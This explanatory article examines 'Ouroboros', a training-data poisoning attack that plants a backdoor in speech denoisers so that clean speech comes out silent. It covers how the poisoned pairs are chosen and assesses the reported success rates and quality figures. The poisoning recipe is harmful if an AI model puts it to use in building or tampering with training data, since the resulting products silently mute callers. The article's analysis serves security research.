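# Can ordinary clean speech trigger a backdoor in a deployed speech enhancement system?

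## What do speech enhancement and backdoor mean?

Speech enhancement is the removal of noise from speech. A speech enhancement model, or denoiser, takes a noisy recording of a voice and outputs an estimate of the voice without background noise such as a fan or traffic. Videoconferencing software and speech recognisers (models that turn speech into text) already use denoisers, and hearing aids may do so in future (Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025, *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*).

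Suppose a person joins a call from a quiet room. The microphone works, the voice is clear, and there is hardly any noise to remove, but the denoiser sends silence. The same program worked well on a noisy train the day before. In *Ouroboros*, Zhou, Huang and Yan (2026) trained denoisers that behave this way in a laboratory by altering part of the training data. Whether this could happen in a product that people use every day is a separate question, and answering it requires some terms from audio engineering and computer security.

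### How a denoiser learns

The microphone picks up x = y + n, where y is the clean speech and n is the noise. A denoiser is a function f with many adjustable values, called parameters. Its output f(x) should be as close as possible to y.

Developers seldom have a noisy recording and a noise-free recording of the same moment, so they manufacture them. They take clean speech, add noise from a separate recording, and keep both the mixture and the original. The two together are a training pair. Shetu, Habets and Brendel (2026), in *A Comparison of Generative and Discriminative Methods for Speech Enhancement*, mixed about 1,000 hours of audio in this way for each of their two training sets. Training then looks for the parameters that make the following sum as small as possible over all pairs i:

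Σᵢ L( f(xᵢ), yᵢ )

L is the loss, a number that grows with the difference between the model's output and the clean target. A common choice is the sum of the squared differences at every frequency and moment. The training program runs a noisy recording through the model, computes the loss, changes the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. In the comparison by Shetu and colleagues, a standard model needed around 200,000 of these steps to reach its best performance.

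The formula does not test whether y is good speech, or speech at all. The target is whatever the data set lists, and developers accept targets in bulk. For *DPDFNet*, a denoiser for small devices, Rika, Sapir and Gus (2025) combined a public collection containing 760 hours of clean speech with 4,000 hours of read speech from another source. They noted that the "clean" speech in the first collection still contained some noise, and they ran all the speech through an existing denoiser before using it.

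When the speech is already clean, n is zero, x equals y, and the correct output is the unchanged input. In theory, this is the easiest case for a denoiser. But even models without a backdoor make mistakes with speech, so a missing word on a call is not evidence of tampering. Rika and colleagues found that their model sometimes suppressed the voice along with the noise, and they added a penalty to the loss to discourage this.

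### Predictive and generative models

Many denoisers work on a spectrogram, a grid that gives the strength of the sound at each frequency in each short slice of time. Predictive models learn a single mapping from the noisy grid to the clean one. Some estimate the clean signal directly, while others estimate a mask, a grid of multipliers that the program applies to the noisy input. *Generalizability of Predictive and Generative Speech Enhancement Models to Pathological Speakers* (2025) uses the traditional mask, the ratio of the clean magnitude to the noisy magnitude in each cell. If the voice alone has magnitude 2 in a cell and the mixture has magnitude 8, the multiplier is 0.25. Cells full of voice get a value near 1, and cells full of noise get a value near 0.

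DPDFNet's first stage works this way, using multipliers for 32 frequency bands spaced roughly according to human hearing. A second stage restores the fine structure of the voice up to 4,800 Hz. A mask of zeros turns any input into silence, so a model of this type can output silence without any added components.

Generative models learn what clean speech is like in general, as a probability distribution, and then produce speech that fits both this distribution and the noisy recording. One type, the diffusion model, starts from the noisy recording with random noise added and works back towards clean speech in steps. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) used 25 steps in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* Flow matching also moves from noisy to clean speech in steps, but along a path with no randomness. A generative adversarial network (GAN) needs only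 one pass. During its training, a second network learns to tell the model's output from real clean speech, and the model learns to produce output that the second network mistakes for real speech.

However, a generative model can produce speech that nobody spoke. *Predictive-Generative Drift Decomposition for Speech Enhancement and Separation* (2026) warns that such models may change the words. Shetu and colleagues found that the output contained sound absent from the original, though mainly when the noise was at least five times as powerful as the voice.

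Predictive models, which Shetu and colleagues call discriminative, already run on many consumer devices. Most generative models in the literature are very large, and many have to run repeatedly for each recording, which makes them harder to use in a live call. The distinction between the two classes is not strict. According to *Rethinking Flow and Diffusion Bridge Models for Speech Enhancement* (2026), each step of certain generative models amounts in theory to running a predictive one. For the quiet-room case, the training data matter more than the class. Zhou and colleagues restrict their claim to models that learn from training pairs, and they tested two predictive and two generative models of this kind.

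### Noise, level and quality

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) expresses how much stronger the speech is than the noise, in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 · log₁₀( power of y / power of x − y )

Here x − y is the noise, which is the mixture minus the clean speech. If the speech has 1,000 times the power of the noise, the logarithm is 3 and the SNR is 30 dB. At 20 dB, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise. At 0 dB, they have equal power, and below 0 dB the noise is stronger.

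The SNR grows without limit as the noise approaches zero, so "clean speech" can only mean speech with an SNR above some chosen value. Finding the value at which a particular model changes its behaviour takes an experiment. The formula also requires y, which is available to someone who mixed the recording but not to a program in the middle of a live call, so any SNR the program reports is an estimate.

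SNR is silent on loudness, since turning up a recording raises voice and noise together. For level, engineers use decibels relative to full scale (dBFS), that is, relative to the loudest value that a digital signal can hold. With that value set to 1,

level in dBFS = 20 · log₁₀( RMS )

where RMS, the root mean square, is a kind of average size of the signal. The factor is 20 because RMS measures amplitude, and power goes with the square of amplitude. Zhou and colleagues count an output as silent when its RMS is 0.0005 or less. The logarithm of 0.0005 is about −3.3, which gives a level of about −66 dBFS. In ordinary 16-bit audio, where values run up to roughly 32,768, this is a signal that typically strays about 16 steps from zero.

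They place the limit of human hearing near −60 dBFS. Whether a listener can hear a sound at a given digital level also depends on the playback volume, but on a call at normal volume, anything at or below −60 dBFS is effectively silent.

The third measure is PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) standardised in 2001. It compares a processed recording with the clean original and predicts how listeners would rate the sound. Raw scores run from −0.5 to 4.5, and higher is better. A wideband version for headphones came later, and scores from different versions are not interchangeable. In the comparison by Shetu and colleagues, the noisy recordings in one standard test set scored 1.58, and their denoisers raised this to between 2.45 and 3.30.

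PESQ was designed for narrowband telephone lines. According to the ITU (2023), it gives unreliable results with the packet-loss repair and automatic gain changes typical of internet calls. The ITU deleted the standard on 5 January 2024 in favour of a successor, P.863, according to its *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2024), but researchers still report PESQ scores.

PESQ's narrow scope is a more serious limit than its age when it is used to judge a backdoor. It predicts sound quality but does not check the words, and a score covers only the recordings that someone chose to test. Zhou and colleagues computed it on noisy inputs to see whether their tampering had harmed normal operation, but a model can score well on those inputs and still fail completely on clean speech.

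### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a hidden rule, learned in training, that makes a model misbehave on certain inputs and work normally on the rest. The trigger is the property of an input that sets the backdoor off. In the classic case, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) trained a road-sign recogniser on data that included stop signs that had a small sticker and were labelled as speed limits. The model read more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed limits, while its average accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within three percentage points of an untampered model's.

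In a backdoored denoiser, f(x) is close to y unless the input contains the trigger, in which case f(x) is close to an output the attacker chose in advance, such as silence or a fixed phrase. Gu and colleagues explain that the user usually specifies the architecture, so the attacker can't add a separate trigger detector and has to find parameters that make the same network detect the trigger. The program's code therefore looks like that of an ordinary model.

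Attackers usually plant such a rule by poisoning the training data. The poisoning rate is the share of training pairs they alter. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that the model still learned a backdoor when tampered images made up only 10% of the training set.

The success rate is the share of trigger inputs that produce the attacker's output. Computing it requires a rule for what counts as that output, such as the RMS limit of 0.0005 for silence. A success rate of 99% means that the backdoor fires on 99 of every 100 inputs that carry the trigger. It does not measure how many inputs carry the trigger in daily use, which matters just as much for the risk to a product.

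Whether clean speech counts as a trigger depends on the definition. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines a trigger pattern as a transformation of the input or an insertion into it, and adds that backdoor attacks require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. The sticker fits this definition. A clean-speech trigger does not, because it is only the near absence of noise in the speech, and nobody adds anything to the input. The definition from Gu and colleagues is more useful here because it allows a trigger to be any secret property that the attacker chooses. Activation is passive when normal use supplies that property and the attacker neither sends nor plays anything.

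The "trojan" entry in Vassilev and colleagues' glossary adds the condition that the trigger must be rare in normal operation, so that users don't grow suspicious. This is a problem for an attacker who relies on clean speech, because if a product's users often supply speech that is clean enough, calls go dead and somebody investigates. The backdoor stays hidden if they almost never do, but then it does little damage. Much of the risk therefore depends on how clean the speech is when it reaches the denoiser, which can't be determined from the model alone.

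### Adversarial noise is a different attack

A denoiser can also fail because of adversarial noise, a faint sound computed to make an untampered model fail on a given input. The result may resemble that of a backdoor, but the attacker leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Researchers have done this with several denoisers. Makarov and colleagues start with a finished model, one noisy recording and a phrase they want the model to output instead. Their program calculates a small change to the recording that would bring the output closer to that phrase, applies it, and repeats the process 150 times. A model of human hearing helps keep the added sound quiet enough for the original recording to mask it. Schwarzer and colleagues describe a similar goal, in which the altered input should sound identical to the original but lead to an undesirable output.

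Gu and colleagues compare adversarial inputs to bugs in a model nobody has tampered with, whereas a backdoor is put there by an attacker. To use adversarial noise, the attacker has to add a crafted sound while the system is in use, which requires access to the microphone or the audio stream. The methods just described also require the model's parameters. With a backdoor, the attacker has to tamper with the system before deployment. If the trigger is a sticker, somebody still has to attach it, but if the trigger is clean speech, the attacker has nothing more to do. Protecting the audio stream of a call is therefore a sensible measure against adversarial noise but doesn't help against a clean-speech trigger. To defend against that, the defender has to examine the training data and the model.

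## How can ordinary clean speech act as a trigger?

Zhou and colleagues plant the backdoor by changing some of the training pairs so that the clean speech becomes the input and silence becomes the target. A model trained on the resulting mixture learns to remove noise from noisy speech and to mute clean speech. The attack is named after the ouroboros, the snake that eats its own tail, because the trigger is the kind of sound a denoiser is meant to produce.

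### The poisoned pairs

The training set is D = {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}, where xᵢ is a noisy recording and yᵢ the clean one. The attacker chooses a poisoning rate p, which is 10% in most of the experiments, and an output y_t, which for silence is a signal of zeros. The attacker then computes the SNR of every pair and selects the top p per cent. If T_p is the lowest SNR in that selection, the new training set has two parts:

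D_p = { (yᵢ, y_t) : SNR(xᵢ, yᵢ) ≥ T_p }

D_c = { (xᵢ, yᵢ) : SNR(xᵢ, yᵢ) < T_p }

In a set of 10,000 pairs, D_p contains 1,000 poisoned pairs and D_c contains the other 9,000, unchanged.

The poisoned input is always the clean recording yᵢ, however noisy xᵢ was, so the ranking doesn't make the trigger cleaner. It only determines which unpoisoned pairs the training set loses. When the SNR is high, the noisy recording already resembles its target, so the model learns little from the pair about removing noise. Zhou and colleagues therefore replace these pairs and keep the low-SNR ones, which matter most for normal performance. They also take the clean recordings from the data set itself, to keep the poisoned and unpoisoned parts consistent. Speakers and microphones are then much the same in both parts, so poisoned inputs differ from unpoisoned ones mainly in how noisy they are.

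Training minimises the usual loss over the two parts together:

Σ over D_c of L( f(xᵢ), yᵢ ) + Σ over D_p of L( f(yᵢ), 0 )

The training program doesn't change. The two sums don't conflict as long as every honest input contains some noise, because then no honest pair requires the model to leave clean speech unchanged.

A little statistics shows what the network has to achieve. If the loss is the squared error, the best possible output for an input z is the average of the targets that go with inputs like z. Let q(z) be the probability that a pair with input z comes from D_p. The poisoned target is zero, so the best output is

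f*(z) = (1 − q(z)) · ŷ(z)

where ŷ(z) is the average clean speech that goes with z in the honest pairs. When q is close to 0, the model works normally. When q is close to 1, it outputs silence. In between, the voice merely gets quieter. Speech at −26 dBFS falls to the −66 dBFS limit for silence only if the multiplier is 0.01, which means that q must be at least 0.99. Real networks only approximate f*, and many denoisers use a different loss, but the requirement is roughly the same: the network has to separate clean inputs from noisy ones with great confidence.

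In the training data, honest inputs have an SNR below T_p and poisoned inputs have no noise, so no training pair lies between the two. The SNR at which the output switches from speech to silence in that range depends on how the network generalizes. Zhou and colleagues did not measure this switching point. Smartphone recordings from a quiet room did trigger their backdoor, and such recordings always contain a little noise, so the input evidently doesn't have to be perfectly clean.

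### Why a denoiser can learn the rule

Neural networks are meant to recognise properties of their inputs and treat inputs with those properties differently, as Gu and colleagues point out. A road-sign recogniser doesn't need to detect stickers unless an attacker makes them a trigger, but a denoiser needs some estimate of how clean its input is to do its ordinary job. A mask model, for example, has to estimate how much of each cell is voice to choose a multiplier. If the multipliers are near 1 wherever there is voice, the input was clean. The attacker's rule needs little more than this estimate and a different response when the speech is clean.

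The best theoretical support comes from image processing. Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues (2026), in *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality*, studied "blind" denoisers, which receive a noisy image but not the noise level. During training, the program adds random noise of varying strength σ, and the network sees only the result. The noise level can then be read off from what the network removes:

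σ̂ = ‖x − f(x)‖ / √d

Here x is the noisy image, d is the number of values in it, and the double bars denote the overall size of the difference. On photographs of faces, this estimate stayed close to the actual noise level throughout image generation.

According to Kadkhodaie and colleagues, this works because an image has many values but real images vary in comparatively few ways. The noise affects every value, so each one provides some evidence about a single unknown number, the noise level. In an artificial example where the data varied in only two ways, the estimates were unreliable when each sample had 2 values, but the method succeeded with 500. *A statistical theory for blind denoising* (2026) treats estimating the noise level from one sample as a statistical problem in its own right, again for Gaussian noise, which is random and equally strong everywhere.

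Speech seems to meet the theory's main condition, because one second of audio sampled at 16 kHz has 16,000 values and a human voice can vary in far fewer ways. But the theory applies only as an analogy, since traffic and chatter are not Gaussian noise and they come and go within a sentence.

In *Probing Layer-Wise Robustness and Sensitivity of Speech Enhancement Models*, Amar, Ivry and Cohen (2025) looked inside three trained speech denoisers. One of them, MP-SENet, is a model that Zhou and colleagues attacked. Amar and colleagues mixed 824 clean utterances with 18 noise recordings at every whole-number SNR from −10 to 30 dB. For each layer of the network, they scored how similar its internal values were for the noisy and clean recordings, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

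In a denoiser called MUSE, the similarity at 0 dB was about 0.99 in the first layer but only about 0.25 at the start of the last block of layers. The later layers changed steadily as the SNR rose. MP-SENet also became more sensitive with depth, while the third model, Demucs, was most stable in its middle layers. Amar and colleagues ran the same test on a MUSE network with random parameters. The similarity never fell below 0.98, and the most sensitive layer responded to SNR over 20 times more weakly than the trained network's most sensitive layer. The response to noise therefore comes from learning to denoise rather than from the architecture.

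This shows that internal values vary systematically with cleanness in an untampered denoiser, and poisoned training could exploit that variation. It doesn't prove that a network can estimate the SNR from a single recording, because the measure always compares a noisy recording with the clean version of the same utterance. In MUSE and MP-SENet, the values at 30 dB were already close to those for perfectly clean speech. A rule that relied on these values would probably treat the two similarly, though nobody has tested this on a backdoored model.

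The method doesn't guarantee that the models learn what Zhou and colleagues call the universal acoustic characteristics of clean speech. Clean recordings in a research data set usually have other things in common, such as very quiet pauses and little echo, and a network may learn to respond to any of these. The quiet-room recordings, which came from a different microphone and different surroundings, make it less likely that the models rely on a cue specific to the data set, but they don't show which feature of clean speech acts as the trigger.

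### What the attacker can and cannot do

Zhou, Huang and Yan assume that the attacker can alter only the training data, as when a company trains on contaminated data from an outside supplier. The attacker doesn't know the model's architecture, the training algorithm or where the finished model will run, and never alters the audio when the model is in use.

This attacker needs little knowledge but considerable access. The attacker has to alter finished training pairs, or the step that produces them, because the input and target must be mismatched. Adding odd recordings to a collection of clean speech isn't enough if the developer later makes the pairs from it. Evidence that the method works would not show how often a product's supply chain allows this access.

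Earlier audio backdoors mostly targeted classifiers, such as programs that spot a keyword or recognise a speaker, and attackers triggered them by adding a tone, a noise or a short clip to the input. In a meeting or a voice assistant, however, the denoiser processes whatever the users say, and an outsider can't reliably alter that stream. Zhou and colleagues therefore conclude that added triggers are impractical here and that the trigger should be something users supply themselves, such as clean speech.

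The conclusion is too strong for a single device, because an attacker can add a sound to the audio without editing the stream. In *Can You Hear It?* (2021), an inaudible tone played from a loudspeaker changed the output of an Android app. An attacker in the same room could try something similar with a denoiser, but a tone too high to hear wouldn't work if the denoiser runs on audio sampled at 16 kHz, which carries nothing above 8 kHz.

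Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Devil in the Room*, found that echo and background noise can distort an added trigger so much that it no longer works. They instead trained recognisers of commands and speakers to respond to the pattern of reflections in a particular room. The attacker then needs no added sound, but has to be in that room to speak.

The argument is much better for an attack on thousands of users in different places, where nobody could play a sound into every room. Clean speech has the advantage there because users supply it themselves, not because it is a stronger trigger. When Zhou and colleagues mixed a 64 Hz hum directly into the input of the same denoisers, the hum worked about as well as clean speech.

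### A common trigger or a controllable one

Passive activation makes the trigger easier to deliver but gives the attacker less control over when the backdoor fires. To silence a particular person in a particular meeting, the attacker would have to make that person's room quiet. The attacker also cannot stop the backdoor from firing for other people whose speech is clean, whether a company's director, a student with a good headset, or an engineer testing a new version in a quiet office. If somebody switches on a fan, the voice may return. The attacker can predict only that the affected users will be people with good microphones and quiet rooms.

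A backdoor can be triggered by ordinary speech and still target one person. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, tampered with speech recognisers so that they output a fixed phrase whenever a chosen person spoke. With two minutes of real recordings of the actor Judi Dench, plus synthetic speech in her voice, the backdoor in one version of OpenAI's recogniser Whisper fired on 90.2% of her new recordings and on 1.7% of other people's. The attacker has to retrain the model directly, which Ouroboros does not require. Still, the result shows that Ouroboros cannot single out a victim because its trigger is clean speech, which anyone with a quiet room can supply, rather than one person's voice.

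| Trigger | What sets it off | Does the attacker choose the victim? | Does the attacker choose the moment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaudible tone (*Can You Hear It?*) | The attacker's loudspeaker | Yes, within range of the sound | Yes |
| Echo of one room (Chen and colleagues) | The attacker speaking in that room | Yes, by choosing the room | Yes |
| One person's voice (Krčo and colleagues) | The victim speaking | Yes, before training | No |
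| Clean speech (Zhou and colleagues) | Any user speaking in clean conditions | No | No |

The attacker's lack of control also makes the backdoor harder to hide. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes a backdoored model as one that has learned two tasks and switches to the attacker's task when an input has a certain feature. The feature may occur naturally. For example, a model might rate every film review as positive if it mentions a certain name. But only a small share of inputs should have the feature, because the two tasks require different outputs for those inputs and the model can't get both right. With a clean-speech trigger, that share depends on the users' rooms and equipment, which the attacker can't influence.

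Research on text classifiers shows that ordinary writing can accidentally activate a backdoor when the trigger is an everyday sentence. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) examined a classifier of film reviews whose trigger was a sentence about seeing the film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. The full sentence activated the backdoor in about 96% of cases, and the part about watching the film with friends, which a genuine reviewer might well write, did so in about 94%. Yang and colleagues call the rate of such accidents the false triggered rate and warn that ordinary users could expose the backdoor by setting it off. A rare word avoids this problem, but it looks so out of place in a sentence that a simple filter can detect it.

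More specific triggers cause fewer accidental activations. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a hidden rule in a language model that responds to one to five specialist terms in the same query, and longer combinations lead to fewer false activations. Echo can also cause accidental activations because it affects everyone in the room, so Chen and colleagues made their echo backdoor respond only to one class of speech, such as a particular command. Ouroboros has no such second condition. Strictly speaking, its false triggered rate isn't defined, because clean audio from an innocent user is the intended trigger.

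Suppose that N people each make one call a day, that a share c of the calls is clean enough, and that the success rate is s. The expected number of silenced calls per day is then

N · c · s

With 1,000 users, c = 1% and s = 99%, about ten calls fail every day. If c is 1 in 10,000, about one call fails every ten days, and the user will probably blame the microphone. If the trigger is a secret tone, c is practically zero for ordinary users, so the backdoor stays inactive until the attacker plays the tone.

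The failures would also be spread unevenly. Someone who works in a quiet study might have their voice removed on every call, while someone in an open-plan office never would. An average failure rate would therefore overstate the problem for most users, who may see no fault, and understate it for those affected. An affected user's fault recurs under the same conditions, so it is much easier to report and reproduce than a single silent call.

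An attacker who wants to eavesdrop on a bank or interrupt one politician gets nothing useful from using ordinary clean speech as a trigger. It suits someone who wants to damage a product or its maker and doesn't mind who is affected. But the backdoor is active from the first day, so it may be discovered before the product has many users.

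## What did the experiments with clean-speech triggers measure?

In the laboratory, clean speech silenced the tampered models at least 99.27% of the time, and the models still handled noisy speech almost as well as untampered ones. Zhou and colleagues obtained these results with four denoisers and two research data sets. They also ran a smaller test with speech they recorded on a smartphone in a quiet room.

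### The models and the data

Two of the four models are predictive. Lu, Ai and Ling (2023) built *MP-SENet*, which cleans the magnitude and phase of the sound in parallel (phase is the position of each frequency within its cycle). *An Investigation of Incorporating Mamba for Speech Enhancement* (2024) describes SEMamba, a similar model with a different core network, called Mamba.

Zhou and colleagues class the other two models, FlowSE and CMGAN, as generative. FlowSE (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses flow matching and runs its network five times for each recording. CMGAN (Abdulatif, Cao and Yang, 2022) is a borderline case. It uses a mask, as many predictive models do, and a second branch that refines the masked sound. It counts as a GAN because a second network takes part in its training, but that network learns to predict PESQ scores, and the denoiser learns to raise them.

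The first data set, VoiceBank-DEMAND, has 11,572 training recordings from 28 speakers and 824 test recordings from two other speakers, according to *Unrestricted Global Phase Bias-Aware Single-channel Speech Enhancement with Conformer-based Metric GAN* (2024). The signal-to-noise ratio is 0, 5, 10 or 15 dB in the training recordings and 2.5, 7.5, 12.5 or 17.5 dB in the test recordings. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attacker alters about 1,157 training pairs.

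The second data set, WSJ0-CHiME3, combines speech from a *Wall Street Journal* collection with separately recorded noise. Researchers mix the two themselves, so versions differ. *Speech Enhancement and Dereverberation with Diffusion-based Generative Models* (2022) uses SNRs from 0 to 20 dB, while *Extending DNN-based Multiplicative Masking to Deep Subband Filtering for Improved Dereverberation* (2023) uses −6 to 14 dB, with 12,777 training and 651 test recordings. Zhou and colleagues don't state their range. The top 10% of pairs would begin at about 18 dB if they used the first range, or about 12 dB if they used the second.

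In either case, a wide gap separates the honest inputs from the poisoned ones. Speech in a product would not divide so neatly.

### Success rates and speech quality

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues also trained each model with a conventional trigger, a 64 Hz tone added to the speech at an SNR of 15 dB. At that ratio the speech has about 32 times the power of the tone. The poisoning rate was 10% for both triggers, and the attacker's target output was silence.

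| Data set | Model | Success rate, clean speech | Success rate, tone | PESQ, untampered | PESQ change, clean speech | PESQ change, tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceBank-DEMAND | MP-SENet | 99.88% | 99.64% | 3.467 | −1.52% | −1.90% |
| VoiceBank-DEMAND | SEMamba | 99.27% | 99.39% | 3.363 | −1.96% | −2.20% |
| VoiceBank-DEMAND | CMGAN | 99.39% | 99.88% | 2.721 | −0.26% | −3.16% |
| VoiceBank-DEMAND | FlowSE | 100% | 95.27% | 2.995 | +1.80% | −0.57% |
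| WSJ0-CHiME3 | MP-SENet | 100% | 99.54% | 3.432 | −2.06% | −2.68% |
| WSJ0-CHiME3 | SEMamba | 100% | 100% | 3.450 | −2.17% | −2.40% |
| WSJ0-CHiME3 | CMGAN | 100% | 100% | 2.900 | +1.31% | +0.59% |
| WSJ0-CHiME3 | FlowSE | 100% | 100% | 3.058 | −0.09% | −0.36% |

Every success rate on VoiceBank-DEMAND matches a whole number of recordings out of 824, so Zhou and colleagues evidently ran the clean version of every test recording through the model. The lowest success rate for clean speech, 99.27%, means that 818 recordings came out silent and six did not. On SEMamba, the results for the tone and clean speech differed by one recording. The only sizeable gap was on FlowSE, where the tone failed on 39 recordings and clean speech failed on none.

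The RMS limit probably applies to the whole output, so a recording with one word left at normal volume would count as a failure even if the rest was muted. The six failures may therefore include some partly muted speech.

For 824 successes in 824 attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 99.6% to 100%. This interval accounts only for chance in which recordings were tested, and it assumes that the recordings are independent, although only two people spoke them. It does not account for variation between training runs. A network starts from random parameters and sees its data in random order, so a second run on the same poisoned data could learn the backdoor better or worse. Krčo and colleagues trained their speaker-triggered backdoor three times, and its success rate averaged 90.2%, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues report no repeated runs. Luck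 alone is unlikely to explain eight results close to 100%, but smaller differences between their figures are less reliable.

This applies above all to the PESQ scores. The largest fall with the clean-speech trigger is 0.075 points, for SEMamba on WSJ0-CHiME3. For comparison, Lee and colleagues give a 95% interval of ±0.05 for their own model's average score on VoiceBank-DEMAND, although comparing two models on the same recordings is more precise because hard recordings lower both scores. In design experiments by Abdulatif and colleagues, reversing the order of two processing stages changed CMGAN's score by 0.02, and the choice of function at the mask's output changed it by up to 0.11.

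Both predictive models lost between 0.05 and 0.08 points on both data sets, so a small real loss is plausible. The generative models' scores fell slightly in two runs and rose in the other two. Zhou and colleagues suggest that generative models tolerate the loss of training pairs better because they learn what clean speech is like, and that the silent targets may even teach them to suppress noise. This is possible, but chance would explain the rises just as well, and four single runs, two of them with a model that relies partly on a mask, can't establish their explanation.

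Clean speech lowered PESQ less than the tone did in all eight comparisons, by 0.008 to 0.079 points. The consistency of the differences is stronger evidence of an advantage than their size. However, Zhou and colleagues don't say whether they also selected the pairs for the tone by SNR. If they selected them at random, the choice of pairs could explain some of the advantage.

The experiments measured PESQ only on noisy inputs and did not count wrong or missing words, so the scores could hide an occasional lost word. The results do give an indirect clue about the SNR at which the output switches from speech to silence. About a quarter of the VoiceBank-DEMAND test recordings have an SNR of 17.5 dB. If the tampered MP-SENet had silenced all of these, its average PESQ score would have dropped by far more than 0.05 points, so the switch for that model must lie mostly above 17.5 dB.

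### CMGAN's low starting score

The untampered CMGAN in the backdoor experiments had a PESQ score of 2.721 on VoiceBank-DEMAND, while Abdulatif and colleagues reported 3.41 for their CMGAN on the same data set. The unprocessed noisy recordings score 1.97, so the untampered model improved the score by 0.75 points, about half the published model's 1.44. Abdulatif and colleagues' CMGAN reached 3.24 even without its PESQ-predicting network.

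Zhou and colleagues say they used the default settings in the official code. Cao's code page for *CMGAN* shows the score of 3.41 alongside a single training command, so the defaults alone don't explain the gap. The other three models came closer to their developers' published scores. MP-SENet was 0.03 points below 3.50, FlowSE 0.13 below 3.12, and SEMamba 0.19 below 3.55.

This matters because several of the further experiments used CMGAN, including those on the poisoning rate and on filters as a defence. A denoiser that removes less noise has less performance to lose, so the fall of only 0.007 points is weak evidence of how much the same tampering would reduce the performance of a CMGAN that worked as published. The main finding doesn't depend on CMGAN, because MP-SENet performed almost as its developers had reported and clean speech still silenced it in 823 of 824 cases.

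### How many pairs, and which ones

Zhou and colleagues varied the poisoning rate between 2% and 12%, using only CMGAN. They plot the results in a graph and describe the success rate as high even at 2%. On VoiceBank-DEMAND, 2% would be about 231 altered pairs. They recommend 10% for combining a high success rate with acceptable normal performance. The experiment does not show what happens below 2%, or whether a much larger training set would need the same share of altered pairs or only a similar number.

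A second experiment compared three ways of choosing the pairs to alter, with the rate fixed at 10% and VoiceBank-DEMAND as the data set.

| Model | Pairs the attacker alters | Success rate | PESQ on noisy speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMGAN | Random | 76.33% | 2.696 |
| CMGAN | Highest SNR | 99.39% | 2.714 |
| CMGAN | Lowest SNR | 91.87% | 2.678 |
| SEMamba | Random | 94.66% | 3.237 |
| SEMamba | Highest SNR | 99.27% | 3.297 |
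| SEMamba | Lowest SNR | 98.79% | 3.275 |

Selecting the pairs with the highest SNR worked best by both measures, which fits the reasoning behind the method. Removing those pairs also widens the gap between the noisiest poisoned input and the cleanest unpoisoned one, which should make the two groups easier to separate.

The poor result for random selection is harder to explain. The three choices differ only in which honest pairs remain. Removing the noisiest pairs keeps all the cleanest honest inputs, so it should make the separation at least as hard as random removal does. Yet it gave CMGAN a success rate more than 15 points higher. Zhou and colleagues conclude that any fixed rule of selection beats a random one, but they don't explain why. Part of the difference may be chance, because each row comes from a single run and Krčo and colleagues found that success rates varied widely between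 runs.

Altering randomly chosen pairs had the weakest effect, but it still silenced CMGAN on 629 of 824 clean recordings. Someone could therefore have produced a denoiser that failed on most clean speech without calculating any SNR.

### Sixty recordings from a quiet room

For the physical test, Zhou and colleagues used a smartphone to record 60 speech samples at a sampling rate of 16 kHz, in a room with a noise level of at most 30 dBA (decibels adjusted for the ear's sensitivity at different frequencies). Half the voices were male and half female, and half the recordings were in Chinese and half in English.

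The backdoored FlowSE silenced all 60, and MP-SENet silenced 58 (96.7%). The average output level was −93.17 dBFS for FlowSE and −88.03 dBFS for MP-SENet, both far below the limit of −66 dBFS. In 16-bit audio, −93 dBFS is less than one step of the scale, so a saved file would be mostly zeros and turning up the volume would not bring the voice back.

With only 60 recordings, the true success rates could be somewhat lower than the measured ones. If the true rate is p, the chance of 60 successes in a row is p⁶⁰, which drops below 2.5% when p is less than about 94%. This gives a 95% interval of about 94 to 100% for FlowSE. The interval for MP-SENet is about 88 to 100%, so the test doesn't show that one model is more vulnerable than the other.

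The intervals also assume that the recordings are a random sample of the speech in question. Zhou and colleagues describe one room and one smartphone, but don't report the distance to the microphone, the echo in the room or the SNR of the recordings. The results therefore apply to speech recorded in much the same way, and only loosely to speech in quiet rooms in general.

The recordings suggest that the backdoor works across languages. Zhou and colleagues don't say which of the two data sets they used to train these models, but both are collections of English speech. FlowSE still silenced all 30 Chinese recordings. MP-SENet failed on only two recordings in total, so it silenced at least 28 of the Chinese ones.

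However, Zhou and colleagues don't report what the two models did with noisy speech from the same phone. If the models had learned to treat some other feature of the recordings as the trigger, such as the phone's effect on the sound, they might have silenced noisy recordings from that phone too. Recording the same people with a fan running would have settled this.

People talk at around 60 dBA, measured a metre away, so speech in a 30 dBA room would have an SNR of roughly 30 dB, or less if the microphone adds noise. If MP-SENet was trained on VoiceBank-DEMAND, its switch from speech to silence would then lie somewhere between 17.5 dB, where the noise has about 1/56 of the power of the speech, and roughly 30 dB, where it has about 1/1,000. How many users the backdoor would affect depends heavily on where in this range the switch lies.

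### A fixed phrase instead of silence

Zhou and colleagues also replaced the silent target with a recording of a synthetic voice saying "this is a test". They counted a success only when the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed the model's output as exactly this phrase. On VoiceBank-DEMAND, the success rate was 84.15% for CMGAN and 46.24% for FlowSE. PESQ on noisy speech rose slightly, by 1.91% for CMGAN and 0.70% for FlowSE.

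Zhou and colleagues conjecture that the gap between CMGAN and FlowSE comes from the synthetic voices. CMGAN's phrase was generated with Coqui-TTS and FlowSE's with Pyttsx3, which they consider lower quality. The explanation is reasonable, since a recogniser has more trouble with an unclear voice. But they changed the model and the voice together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The obvious check would have been to train FlowSE with the Coqui-TTS phrase.

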